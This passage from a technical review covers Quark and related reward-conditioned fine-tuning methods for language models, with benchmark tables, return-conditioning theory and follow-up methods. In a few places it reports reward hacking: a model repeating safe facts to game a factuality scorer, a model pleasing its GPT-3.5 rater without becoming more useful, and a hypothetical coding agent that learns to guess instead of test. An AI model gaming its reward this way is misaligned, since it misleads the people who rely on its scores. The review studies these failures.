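| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.520 | 0.257 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.360 | 0.093 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.128 | 0.021 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

In the 2022 figures, DExperts was almost four times as likely as Quark to produce a toxic continuation for a given prompt. After rescoring, the two were nearly equal on this measure, but Quark's average maximum toxicity was still clearly lower. The comparison is imperfect because Perspective may have changed again between the two rescorings.

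Deng and Raffel's own method, RAD, leaves the language model unchanged. At each step of generation, a small reward model rates the most likely next tokens, and RAD raises the probabilities of those with high ratings. At one setting, RAD matched the rescored Quark's average maximum toxicity of 0.148 and had a lower toxicity probability, 0.005, but its perplexity was higher, at 13.7 compared with Quark's 12.47. RAD's reward model was trained on comments labelled by people, not on Perspective scores. Generation with GPT-2 large took 3.4 times as much computation as usual with RAD, whereas Quark adds no computation after training.

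Quark compares more favorably with RAD on sentiment. At a perplexity of about 14.6, 35% of RAD's continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 47% of Quark's. Stronger settings raised RAD's share to 64%, but also raised its perplexity to 39. Quark had the advantage of being trained with the same classifier that judged the test.

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, trained models to give an unwanted continuation a lower probability than a wanted one for the same prompt. They compared Click with Quark only on repetition, where Click's diversity was 0.72 and Quark's 0.35. They left out the combination of Quark and unlikelihood training, which had scored 0.67. Click's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was also higher, at 31.80. Zheng and colleagues couldn't have people compare the two methods' outputs because Quark's weren't available.

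The Click paper's sentiment table omits Quark, although the paper used the same test prompts and classifier. With Click, 86% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, nearly twice Quark's share, but their perplexity was 57.43. Quark looks weak on this test if only control matters, but strong if the text must also stay close to what GPT-2 would normally write.

Two follow-ups share authors with the Quark paper. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) adds a second GPT-2 large that revises the first model's output up to three times. This lowered perplexity to 11.81 and average maximum toxicity to 0.171, compared with the published toxicity of 0.196 for Quark.

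The other follow-up tests Quark's claimed advantage over PPO more directly. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, kept a language model frozen and trained a second model, called an adapter, to adjust its next-token probabilities. They trained the adapter with each algorithm in turn:

| Training algorithm | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
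|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |
| NLPO, a variant of PPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 |

This time PPO had slightly lower toxicity and Quark had slightly better fluency. This reversal and the tied human ratings suggest that the two methods reduce toxicity about equally well, and that small changes in the set-up determine which scores better. Quark's simpler training is still a reason to choose it.

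Copied scores can also make a table misleading. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a toxicity score of 0.327 for unmodified GPT-2 and listed it beside an older score of 0.376 for PPLM, so PPLM seems to increase toxicity, though it was designed to reduce it. They warn that the scores may come from different versions of Perspective. They also report a perplexity of 6.62 for unmodified GPT-2 beside a copied 12.47 for Quark, so Quark seems to nearly double perplexity, though Lu and colleagues measured a rise of 10%.

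### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 large is very small by current standards, but size alone makes little difference to pretrained models' scores on this benchmark. Deng and Raffel measured average maximum toxicity between 0.336 and 0.338 for all four LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues found 0.323 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, almost the same as for GPT-2.

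Toxicity may be harder to remove from models other than GPT-2. The RAD setting that lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.148 lowered the LLaMA models' scores only to between 0.221 and 0.232. Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is a mismatch between LLaMA's tokens and those of their GPT-2 reward model. Quark wouldn't have this problem with a scorer that reads finished text, but these experiments didn't apply Quark to LLaMA.

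Lu, Brahman and colleagues used Quark to steer a much larger model, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its average maximum toxicity was already low, at 0.275. An adapter they had trained on GPT-2 lowered this to 0.150 without further training, and another, trained with a small model that imitated GPT-3, lowered it to 0.101. Quark can therefore help control a model whose parameters are unavailable, provided its next-token probabilities are accessible.

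Instruction tuning doesn't stop models from writing toxic text on harder prompts. Ko and colleagues used the benchmark's "challenging" prompts, which reliably drew toxic text from older models. For 89% of them, at least one of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 25 continuations was toxic, compared with 97% for the pretrained Llama-2. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) used the same prompts on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and reports a toxic rate of 29.5%. It sampled only three continuations per prompt, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the continuations much more alike.

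These tests provide little evidence of how an assistant behaves in conversation, because the model only has to finish half a sentence in up to 20 tokens. They also mainly measure explicit toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise, and can mark replies that oppose hate speech as hateful. A model trained on Perspective's scores could learn to avoid swearing and open insults while still expressing contempt in polite language.

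## When conditioning on high reward produces high reward

Conditioning GPT-2 on the highest-reward tag made it less toxic, but conditioning on high reward doesn't always produce high reward. Research on return-conditioned supervised learning, the family of methods that includes Quark, has identified conditions under which this works and small examples in which it backfires.

### The old policy, reweighted

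A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Return-conditioned methods train a new policy, π, on records from an old policy, π₀. Each record contains a state s, the action a taken there, and the return g, which is the total reward from then until the end of the episode. The training loss for each record is −log π(a | s, g). With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the average loss is lowest when π(a | s, g) equals the frequency of action a among records with state s and return g.

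In those records, the chance of seeing both action a and return g in state s is π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Dividing by the overall chance of g in that state gives Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use this formula to analyse the whole family of methods. An action becomes more likely if it raises the chance of the requested return. The formula doesn't include the action's average return, so these methods can favour actions that got a high return by luck.

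For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose the original model continues "My neighbour is" with "a" 60% of the time and "so" 40% of the time. Of the texts that start with "a", 30% reach the best bin, compared with 5% of those that start with "so", so 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 20% of all texts reach it. Under the best tag, the model therefore learns to start with "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.9, even though each text is scored only once, when it is finished.

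The same reweighting happens at every later token. Each token's numerator is the next token's denominator, so when the factors are multiplied, only the first denominator and the last numerator remain. This gives the same rule for whole outputs that showed how a tag acts on a single prompt. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, a finished text's chance of being in the best bin is either 1 or 0. A perfectly trained model then writes only texts that belong in the best bin, in their original proportions.

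The cancellation works because choosing a token only adds it to the text. The model draws its tokens at random, but this does no harm because the record contains every token it drew. In a card game, the deck also affects the result, so records of wins contain more good hands than usual, and a player who copies the winners' moves won't get their cards. Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitation "cannot re-create the luck", and treats text generation as an example of a deterministic setting, where this problem doesn't arise.

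### A guarantee with three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first theorem covers episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share α of the old policy's episodes earn the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
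- **A consistent target.** After each step, the requested return falls by the reward just earned.

The theorem then limits how far the policy can fall short of the request on average:

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

An episode can fall short by at most H, and the chance that something unusual happens in at least one of its H steps is at most εH, so these events contribute εH² to the bound. The rest of the bound comes from recorded episodes that earned the requested return by luck, and it grows as α shrinks. If 5% of episodes earned that return and a fifth of those did so by luck, then a fifth of the examples the model imitates are misleading.

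If ε is zero, α is above zero and the data are unlimited, the policy achieves exactly the return the user requests. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible return, so the user has to know what to ask for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a request far above anything in the data requires the policy to extrapolate, and training doesn't constrain how it does so. Quark largely avoids this problem because its best tag always refers to samples in the pool, although a particular prompt may have no samples with that tag.

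Two small examples show that a little randomness can greatly reduce reward. In the first, action A always gives a reward of 0.9, while B gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The old policy chooses each half the time. Only B ever gives 1, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 always chooses B and averages 0.1. Here ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, which is useless because no return can exceed 1.

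Asking for a reward of 0.9 would solve that problem, but no requested reward would solve the second. Action C gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten, and D gives 1 one time in ten. The old policy chooses C 10% of the time, so successes with C and successes with D each make up 9% of all episodes. A model asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing C would average 0.9. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues tested this problem at several levels of randomness in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). At every level, return conditioning chose the two actions equally often, and so did plain imitation of the successes.

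### What the bound gives for Quark

Quark treats a whole continuation as one action with one score, so H is 1 and there is no later target to keep consistent. If the reward is 1 for a continuation in the best bin and 0 otherwise, and 20% of each prompt's samples are in the best bin, the shortfall is at most ε × (1/0.2 + 2), or 7ε.

Here ε is the chance that the scorer puts a text in a bin other than its usual one. For the repetition formula, ε is zero, so a perfectly trained model would always reach the best bin. If ε were 0.01, the model would reach it at least 93% of the time. Strictly, ε has to cover every possible text, including those at the edge of a bin, where even slight noise can change the bin. Such errors weaken the bound but do little harm, because a text just below the edge is almost as good as one just above it.

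Coverage is a more serious problem, because Quark sorts samples from all prompts together, and some prompts have few good ones. If 2% of a prompt's samples are in the best bin (α = 0.02), the bound is 52ε. At 0.1%, it is 1,002ε, which is worthless even if the scorer misplaces only one text in a thousand. A prompt with no good samples has no guarantee. Sorting each prompt's samples separately would set α to 0.2 for every prompt, and repeated sampling can supply good samples that the first round lacked.

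Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same result for imitating the top share of episodes, which is even closer to Quark's best bin. Their proof divides by the share of each starting state's episodes that reach the top, which is how their main text defines coverage. Their appendix instead defines it as the share of top episodes that come from each starting state. With 85,000 prompts, that share would be at most 1 in 85,000 for some prompt, and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

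All of this assumes perfect learning. A second theorem accounts for learning errors, which for Quark add a shortfall of at most √(2L)/α, where L is the KL divergence between the correct and the learned distributions, averaged over all prompts and tags. A divergence of 0.001 per token gives L = 0.02 over 20 tokens. With α = 0.2, the bound is then √0.04 / 0.2 = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

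Russo's bound is more useful because it measures the error only on successful examples. An error of 0.02 on those examples lowers the success rate by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound must cover the case where most of the error falls under the best tag. Neither theorem includes the KL penalty, which stops even a perfectly trained model from always reaching the best bin.

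Russo also proves that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate, and gives a formula for the gain. In a one-step problem, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%, a gain 1% as large as that from always choosing the better action.

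At the other extreme, each finished text has a fixed score, so it is either in the best bin or not, and its success rate is 1 or 0. If the mean success rate is 0.2, the variance is 0.16 and the relative improvement is 0.16/0.04 = 4. The success rate rises fivefold, from 20% to 100%, in agreement with the first theorem.

### Combining parts of different episodes

Return conditioning can also fail without any randomness, when the best behaviour combines parts of different episodes. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, some episodes from one starting point reach a junction, always take the wrong turn and earn nothing. Others start elsewhere, reach the same junction, take the correct turn and earn 1. Together, these episodes contain a route from the first starting point to the reward. But no episode from the first starting point earned 1, so a request for 1 from there has no example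 to match.

Dynamic programming, the traditional approach in reinforcement learning, solves this by working backwards. It first calculates that the junction is worth 1, then that any action leading to the junction is also worth 1. Return conditioning can't do this because it labels each action with the result of the episode it occurred in.

In a simulated maze of this kind, a simple return-conditioned network that used only its current position did almost as well as dynamic programming. It followed the common route to the junction and then the successful route from there. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also used the path so far, and no recorded path from that starting point had led to the goal. The simple network also failed when the data included a third, distracting route.

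GPT-2 also conditions on all the preceding text, so two texts share a state only if they begin with exactly the same words. If a continuation starts pleasantly and ends in abuse, Quark puts the whole text in a low-reward bin, and the model learns to associate the pleasant opening with a low-reward tag. But a language model can generalise between similar texts, so it may combine a good opening from one with a good ending from another. Quark would then score the combination and add it to the pool, which a method with a fixed dataset can't do.

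Conditioning on high reward works only if the model produces a good combination of choices in the first place. If a task needs ten correct choices and the model gets each one right one time in ten, only one sample in ten billion succeeds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem that needs about ten billion samples when it is 20 steps long. Avoiding toxicity is easier because most of GPT-2's short continuations are already harmless. The problem is more likely to matter for long proofs or programs.

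### The gambling example

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a clear example of luck misleading a return-conditioned model. An agent can take a guaranteed payment of 1 or choose one of two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The other never pays exactly 1. The training data come from an agent that chose each option a third of the time.

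Among the episodes that earned 1, the safe option appears twice as often as the gamble, because it always pays 1 and the gamble does so half the time. A model asked for 1 therefore takes the safe option two-thirds of the time and gambles the rest:

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The model loses money on average, although it could have achieved exactly the requested return every time. More data from the same agent wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Paster and colleagues saw this with a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. A return-conditioned agent did no better when trained on five million frames of play than on 5% of them.

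### A noisy rater

The same thing can happen to the highest-reward bin. Suppose half of a model's outputs always score 0.7. The other half are risky, and a rater gives each of them 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The risky outputs average 0.3, so the model averages 0.5 overall.

In the first pool, 15% of samples are risky outputs that scored 1, 50% are steady outputs that scored 0.7, and 35% are risky outputs that scored 0. If the pool is split into five equal bins by reward, three-quarters of the top bin is risky outputs that scored 1 and the rest is steady outputs. Risky outputs average only 0.3 overall, so a model that imitates this bin averages 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40. Conditioning on the top bin therefore produces a lower average reward than the 0.50 the model gets without conditioning.

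The number of bins determines whether the tag helps or harms:

| Number of bins | Risky share of the best bin | Average score under the best tag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.30 |

Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options. Of these, 99 were volatile and averaged 0.5, and one was reliable and averaged 0.9. Imitating the results above a moderately high cut-off worked very well, because the reliable option passed it far more often than the others. With a still higher cut-off, most of the imitated results came from the volatile options, and the average reward fell below where it started. In Lu and colleagues' toxicity experiments, more bins meant less toxicity, but their scorer always gave the same text the same score. With inconsistent scores, the best number of bins could be much lower.

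### Repeating the loop

More rounds can correct some errors and magnify others. In the problem with actions C and D, the model chooses each action half the time when first asked for a return of 1. If later rounds use only fresh episodes, C accounts for 90% of the successes in the next round and 99% in the one after. The average return rises from 0.18 under the old policy to 0.50 with the first request, then to 0.82 and 0.89 after the next two rounds.

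Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that this holds much more generally. Their update multiplies each action's probability by its average return. When the only reward is success or failure at the end, this amounts to imitating the successes. Repeating the update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes, because an action with zero probability stays at zero.

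A policy can still learn to favor an action it rarely takes, but this takes more rounds. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0.9. If the starting policy takes the best action 10% of the time, Brun and Sun's bound guarantees an average reward within 0.01 of the best after 65 rounds. If it takes that action one time in a million, the guarantee requires 175 rounds. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities, and a round of 85,000 samples has only about an 8% chance of containing a one-in-a-million output.

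The noisy rater falls outside this theorem, because the best bin applies a cut-off to graded scores instead of using their averages. If Quark keeps its old samples, adds an equal number in each round and learns perfectly without a penalty, the results are:

| Training round | Risky share of the best bin | Recorded average in the best bin | True average under the best tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.925 | 0.40 |
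| 2 | 94% | 0.98 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The recorded scores in the best bin keep improving while the model gets worse. A developer could notice this by tracking the average score of each new batch, which falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

Repeated rounds can also fail because of how a method collects its data. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied methods that gather episodes under many different requests and pool them. Pooling averages the behaviour learned for each request, which can lower performance by more than the next round of training recovers. In one of their two-task examples, performance fell by 13%. Quark is less exposed to this problem because it requests only the best tag when it collects new samples. Lu and colleagues' run with random tags, which is closer to the pooled methods, produced clearly more toxic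 text than standard Quark.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that repeated return conditioning comes close to the best behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic. They also found an example in a less deterministic environment where a tiny change to the environment causes a sudden jump in performance. Their proofs leave out sampling error and the limits of neural networks, so they don't show how much noise a real language model would tolerate.

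### Where luck enters language tasks

Lu and colleagues' experiments involved almost no luck of this kind. The sentiment classifier and the repetition formula always give a text the same score, and so does Perspective between updates. Paster and colleagues cite conversation as a task with real randomness, because an agent can't control what the other person says. A score given at the end of a conversation depends partly on the user's replies. For example, a presumptuous answer may delight the few users whose needs it happens to match and annoy everyone else, and the highest-reward bin would then contain only the conversations in which it worked.

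Tools also add randomness, since searches return different results and websites sometimes fail. Suppose a coding agent can either test a change carefully or guess at a quick fix. If careful work reliably earns 0.7 and a lucky guess earns 1, the agent is in the same position as the model with the noisy rater, and it would learn to guess when conditioned on its highest reward tag.

Disagreement among human raters can make rewards random even when nothing else is. If only one person scores each sample, a divisive joke can land in the highest-reward bin because it happened to go to someone who liked it. A reward model trained on many people's ratings removes this luck by giving each text one fixed score, but the language model could still exploit the reward model's errors.

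The tests in these papers use games, mazes and simulated robots, so they leave open how large the effect would be for language models.

### Repairs and their costs

Most fixes for randomness replace the actual return with something closer to the expected return. According to Štrupl and colleagues, Schmidhuber proposed this for random environments in the original 2019 paper. When only the rating is random, the simplest way is to score each text several times and sort by the average. With three ratings per text, only 2.7% of the risky outputs in the noisy-rater example would average above 0.7. About 93% of the outputs in the best of five bins would then be steady, and the best tag would average 0.67 instead of 0.40, though this requires three times as many ratings.

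Repeated scoring is harder when the luck occurs inside a conversation or a game, because someone would have to replay the whole episode. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups similar episodes and labels each one with its group's average return. It learns groups that carry no information about chance events. In the gambling problem, ESPER always took the safe payment, while the return-conditioned model earned −0.02 at best. But ESPER trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable, and it needs a model that predicts the environment. In a conversation, that means predicting the user's next reply, and doing so well enough could be harder than the original task.

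Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards and that it can mix two very different behaviours with the same average. Their method replaces the return with a learned code for the future, and penalizes the code for revealing any reward or event that the agent couldn't control. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the value of each and follows the best. The method came close to the best possible result in the problem with actions C and D, but it requires several more learned parts, including a model that proposes codes and another that estimates their value.

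Russo describes a much simpler fix, which is to label each output good or bad at random, with the probability of "good" equal to its score. In the noisy-rater example, 70% of the steady outputs and 30% of the risky ones would get the good label. Imitating the good outputs gives an average of 0.58 after one round and 0.64 after two, and exact imitation can never lower the average.

The drawback is slow progress when scores are close together. An output scoring 0.95 would be only 6% more likely to get the good label than one scoring 0.90, whereas ranking can put them in different bins. The labels would also depend on the scorer's scale, so Quark would become sensitive to badly calibrated scores. With a consistent scorer like Perspective, this change would slow training to fix a problem that hardly exists.

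Work from 2025 has focused on combining parts of different episodes. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the target in each state to the highest future return that any recorded episode earned from there. At the junction in the earlier example, the target would be 1 even if the agent had come from the unsuccessful starting point. On nine simulated-robot datasets, the method scored 602 points in total, compared with 524 for the best of three fixed targets. Adding it to the Decision Transformer produced a smaller gain, from 673 to 688.

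The method needs an extra model to estimate the highest return, and one of its settings depends on how common good episodes are. In a maze test, a setting of 0.95 worked when 10% of the episodes reached the goal, but 0.99 was necessary when only 1% did. The method also does not correct for high scores that come from luck. With the noisy rater, the highest recorded score is 1, so the method would condition on a score that only risky outputs can earn. Liu, Yang and colleagues call failure in random environments a fundamental limitation of return conditioning and leave it as an open problem.

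*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) replaces the recorded return with a learned estimate of each action's value, then conditions on the highest value that the data support. This makes it easier to combine parts of different episodes, but it requires training a value function, the kind of second model that Quark's bins were meant to replace.

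## Tags in words, tags for several qualities, and token-level feedback

Quark's tags start out as meaningless new tokens, and each one marks where a whole text falls on a single scale. Later methods replaced these tags with ordinary words, gave each quality its own set of tags, or scored each token of the text separately. Researchers have also trained models on written comments instead of a fixed set of tags.

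### Ordinary words as tags

ALT (ALignment with Textual feedback), introduced by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, keeps Quark's loop but uses words as tags. For toxicity, it sorts the pool into five bins labeled "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". It puts the label before the prompt, with a separator token between them. Users of the trained model put "nontoxic" before their prompts.

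ALT's average maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark when rescored in the same period. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 0.4% for ALT and 1.8% for Quark. Perplexity was almost the same, at 12.31 for ALT and 12.47 for Quark, so ALT lowered toxicity without reducing fluency.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues attribute ALT's gain over Quark to the change of tags. But their toxicity test compared a newly trained ALT model with the Quark model that Lu and colleagues had released, and the training differed in other ways. Quark took 8,000 steps of 128 examples and ALT took 32,000 steps of 32, so both drew 1.02 million examples, but ALT updated its parameters four times as often. ALT also used an entropy bonus, which Quark's toxicity run may not have had. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

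Their summarization test is more informative because they trained both models themselves, with the same reward model and the same number of samples per post. ALT's labels were "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts against PPO's:

| Method | Win rate against PPO | Reward-model score | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
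| Starting model | – | 2.89 | 31 | – |
| PPO | – | 3.38 | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 36% | 3.52 | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 50% | 3.58 | 46 | 19,000 |

GPT-4's preference for longer text might explain why Quark lost to PPO, but it can't explain why ALT did better than Quark, since ALT's summaries were slightly shorter than Quark's. On news articles, ALT beat PPO in 48% of comparisons and Quark beat PPO in 40%. With only 100 articles, that gap could easily be due to chance.

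ALT matched PPO with about a sixth of the prompts, which Abadal Lloret and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. However, ALT's ten rounds of sampling produced nearly two million summaries, and the reward model had to score them all. The researchers don't report how many summaries PPO generated, so ALT's advantage is clear only where prompts are scarce. Quark used just as few prompts, so putting the tags in words doesn't explain the reduction.

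### Why familiar words may help

In theory, the wording of a tag shouldn't matter. The optimum of Quark's loss depends on which samples share a tag, so an unrestricted model would learn the same distribution for "nontoxic" as for a new token. Any benefit from using words as tags must come from how real models learn.

One plausible reason is that the model has already seen "excellent" and "horrible" in contexts related to their meaning, so it has less to learn in training. Labels such as "very toxic" and "slightly toxic" also share a word, so training on one can affect the model's behaviour under the other, whereas five new tokens start with no such connection. ALT's reward score rose faster than Quark's during the summarization run, as expected under both explanations. Assigning the five labels to the bins at random would test whether their meaning matters, but Abadal Lloret and colleagues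 don't report such a test.

They do compare words with numbers, using an adaptation of SteerLM. Dong, Wang and colleagues introduced SteerLM in 2023 to let users choose the qualities of a reply. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scores existing conversations for attributes such as helpfulness and humour. The language model then learns to write each reply after a string of these scores, and users set the scores when they make a request. Unlike Quark, SteerLM trains mainly in one long run on existing data, with an optional single round of sampling from the model itself at the end.

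For the comparison, Abadal Lloret and colleagues put SteerLM's numerical strings into ALT's training loop. They trained two versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model to answer single requests, and GPT-3.5 assigned each sampled reply to one of four categories. One version was trained with the category in words, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and the other with the same category written as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

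With word tags, the number of replies in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. With number tags, the model became less harmful mainly by refusing to answer or giving unrelated answers, and its perplexity became very large. Both kinds of tag carry the same information in tokens the model already knew, so the result suggests that the meaning of the words helps. It doesn't show that the original SteerLM fails, because that method uses different data and a different training schedule.

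The improvement from tags in words is also less impressive than the percentages suggest. One of the sample ratings in GPT-3.5's instructions gave the top rating to a reply that only asked the user for more detail about the situation. When a user asked the trained ALT model what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, it expressed sympathy and asked to hear more about the situation. The model may have learned to produce replies that GPT-3.5 rates highly without becoming much more useful.

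### Pairs of good and bad outputs

*Chain of Hindsight*, by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), uses only two verbal cues, such as "good" and "bad". Each training text contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, with the matching cue before each answer. The model can therefore use one answer as context while it learns to predict the other, which may make the difference easier to learn. When the trained model is used, the prompt ends with the positive cue.

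As with per-prompt bins, even a difficult prompt gets a good example, but the milder of two abusive answers still gets the "good" cue.

### A set of tags for each quality

Suppose a developer wants explanations that are both plausible and varied. Quark needs one number per text, so the developer might multiply the two scores. An explanation that scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.4 for variety then gets the same product, 0.36, as one that scores 0.6 for both, so the tag can't show the difference.

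Ramnath and colleagues solve this with MARIO, which sorts the samples separately for each quality and puts several tags in front of the prompt. They used it to train T5-large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, to answer questions and explain its answers. The model first learned from explanations written by GPT-3. MARIO then used four scorers:

- Plausibility is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the explanation makes sense.
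- Consistency is the rise in a small model's probability for the correct answer once it reads the explanation.
- Diversity is the repetition formula from the original Quark experiments.
- Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Correctness has two tags and each of the other qualities has five, so there are 250 combinations. In use, the model receives the best tag for every quality. If the qualities were independent, one explanation in 125 would get the best tag for plausibility, consistency and diversity together, compared with one in five for a single set of tags. The model therefore has to learn each tag's effect separately and combine them.

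MARIO has two versions. The "classic" version uses all the tags from the start, while the "additive" version introduces one set at a time. Ramnath and colleagues compared their accuracy on five question-answering datasets with that of the starting model, Quark with the product of the rewards, and repeated fine-tuning on explanations that led to correct answers:

| Dataset | Starting model | Quark, product of rewards | Correct answers only | Classic MARIO | Additive MARIO |
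|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6% | 62.0% | 61.6% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| QuaRel | 77.0% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7% | 61.7% | 65.9% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| NumerSense | 46.2% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| QASC | 58.6% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 59.6% |

Averaged over the datasets, classic MARIO is 1.0 percentage point more accurate than filtering for correct answers, and additive MARIO is 1.4 points more accurate. These gains are small for a more complicated method. The paper marks none of MARIO's accuracy gains over the starting model as statistically significant, but it does mark gains in plausibility as significant on four of the five datasets.

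The product of rewards may be a weak baseline because consistency can be negative. On StrategyQA, the starting model's consistency averages −0.02. If the product used raw scores, an explanation with a consistency of −0.1 would score −0.09 at a plausibility of 0.9 and −0.03 at 0.3, so the less plausible explanation would get the better tag.

Human judgements provide stronger evidence for MARIO. Most raters preferred its explanation to the starting model's for 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. On OpenBookQA, they preferred MARIO's explanation to the filtered model's for 70% of questions and the filtered model's for 23%, although the two models scored almost equally on every automatic measure. Training only for correct answers therefore seems to leave faults in the explanations, some of which the automatic scorers do not detect.

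Optimizing several qualities also involves compromise. Quark with a single reward sometimes beat MARIO on that quality, but only MARIO improved them all. The order of the tags is another setting to tune. Four sets of tags can be arranged in 24 ways, so Ramnath and colleagues tried only two, starting with either the model's strongest quality or its weakest and working through the rest in order. Strongest-first worked better on three datasets and weakest-first on two.

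Adding a second scorer doesn't always stop a model from exploiting the first. In a separate experiment, Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, which they measured by asking a larger model whether the explanation was true. The model learned to repeat safe facts. To explain whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. Adding the diversity reward stopped the repetition, but the explanations became incomplete. When asked whether someone on Venus would be likely to get hypothermia, the model defined hypothermia and didn't mention Venus.

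### Feedback on every token

Because Quark scores only whole texts, even the word "friendly" in "The staff were friendly but useless" ends up under a low-reward tag. Li and colleagues avoid this with TOLE, which scores each token by how much it changes a classifier's prediction:

reward for token i = σ( P(c | y₁…yᵢ) − P(c | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

Here c is the wanted quality, P is the classifier's probability that the text so far has it, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With invented probabilities, the example looks like this:

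| Text so far | Probability of positive sentiment | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were | 0.50 | – | – |
| … friendly | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| … but | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| … useless | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

The three changes add up to −0.40, which is the final probability minus the first. So before the sigmoid is applied, token-level scoring divides the sentence's total among its words.

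Li and colleagues derive the idea from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a token's original probability by P(c | y₁…yᵢ) / P(c | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) when the text must have quality c. Their reward approximates this by using the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. Raising the probability of c from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore earns the same reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first change doubles the probability and the second increases it by only 2%. As a result, the reward undervalues early improvements in text that starts out very unlikely to have quality c.

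Instead of using tags, TOLE divides the rewards into quantile intervals, adds noise within each one, and multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the token's noisy reward. The change in the classifier's probability lies between −1 and 1, so the reward before noise lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Each update therefore favours every sampled token to some degree, and "useless" becomes rarer only because better words are favoured more strongly. TOLE also deletes samples from its pool after a set number of rounds, whereas Quark keeps them all.

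In Li and colleagues' sentiment test, TOLE turned 69% of negative prompts into positive text, compared with 47% for Quark and 43% for PPO. Its perplexity was about the same as Quark's. When turning positive prompts into negative text, TOLE led Quark by only 73% to 71%. On neutral prompts, both methods succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the toxicity test, TOLE's average maximum toxicity was 0.206, compared with 0.237 for the version of Quark that Li and colleagues retrained. These figures aren't comparable with Quark's original 0.196 because the set-up was different.

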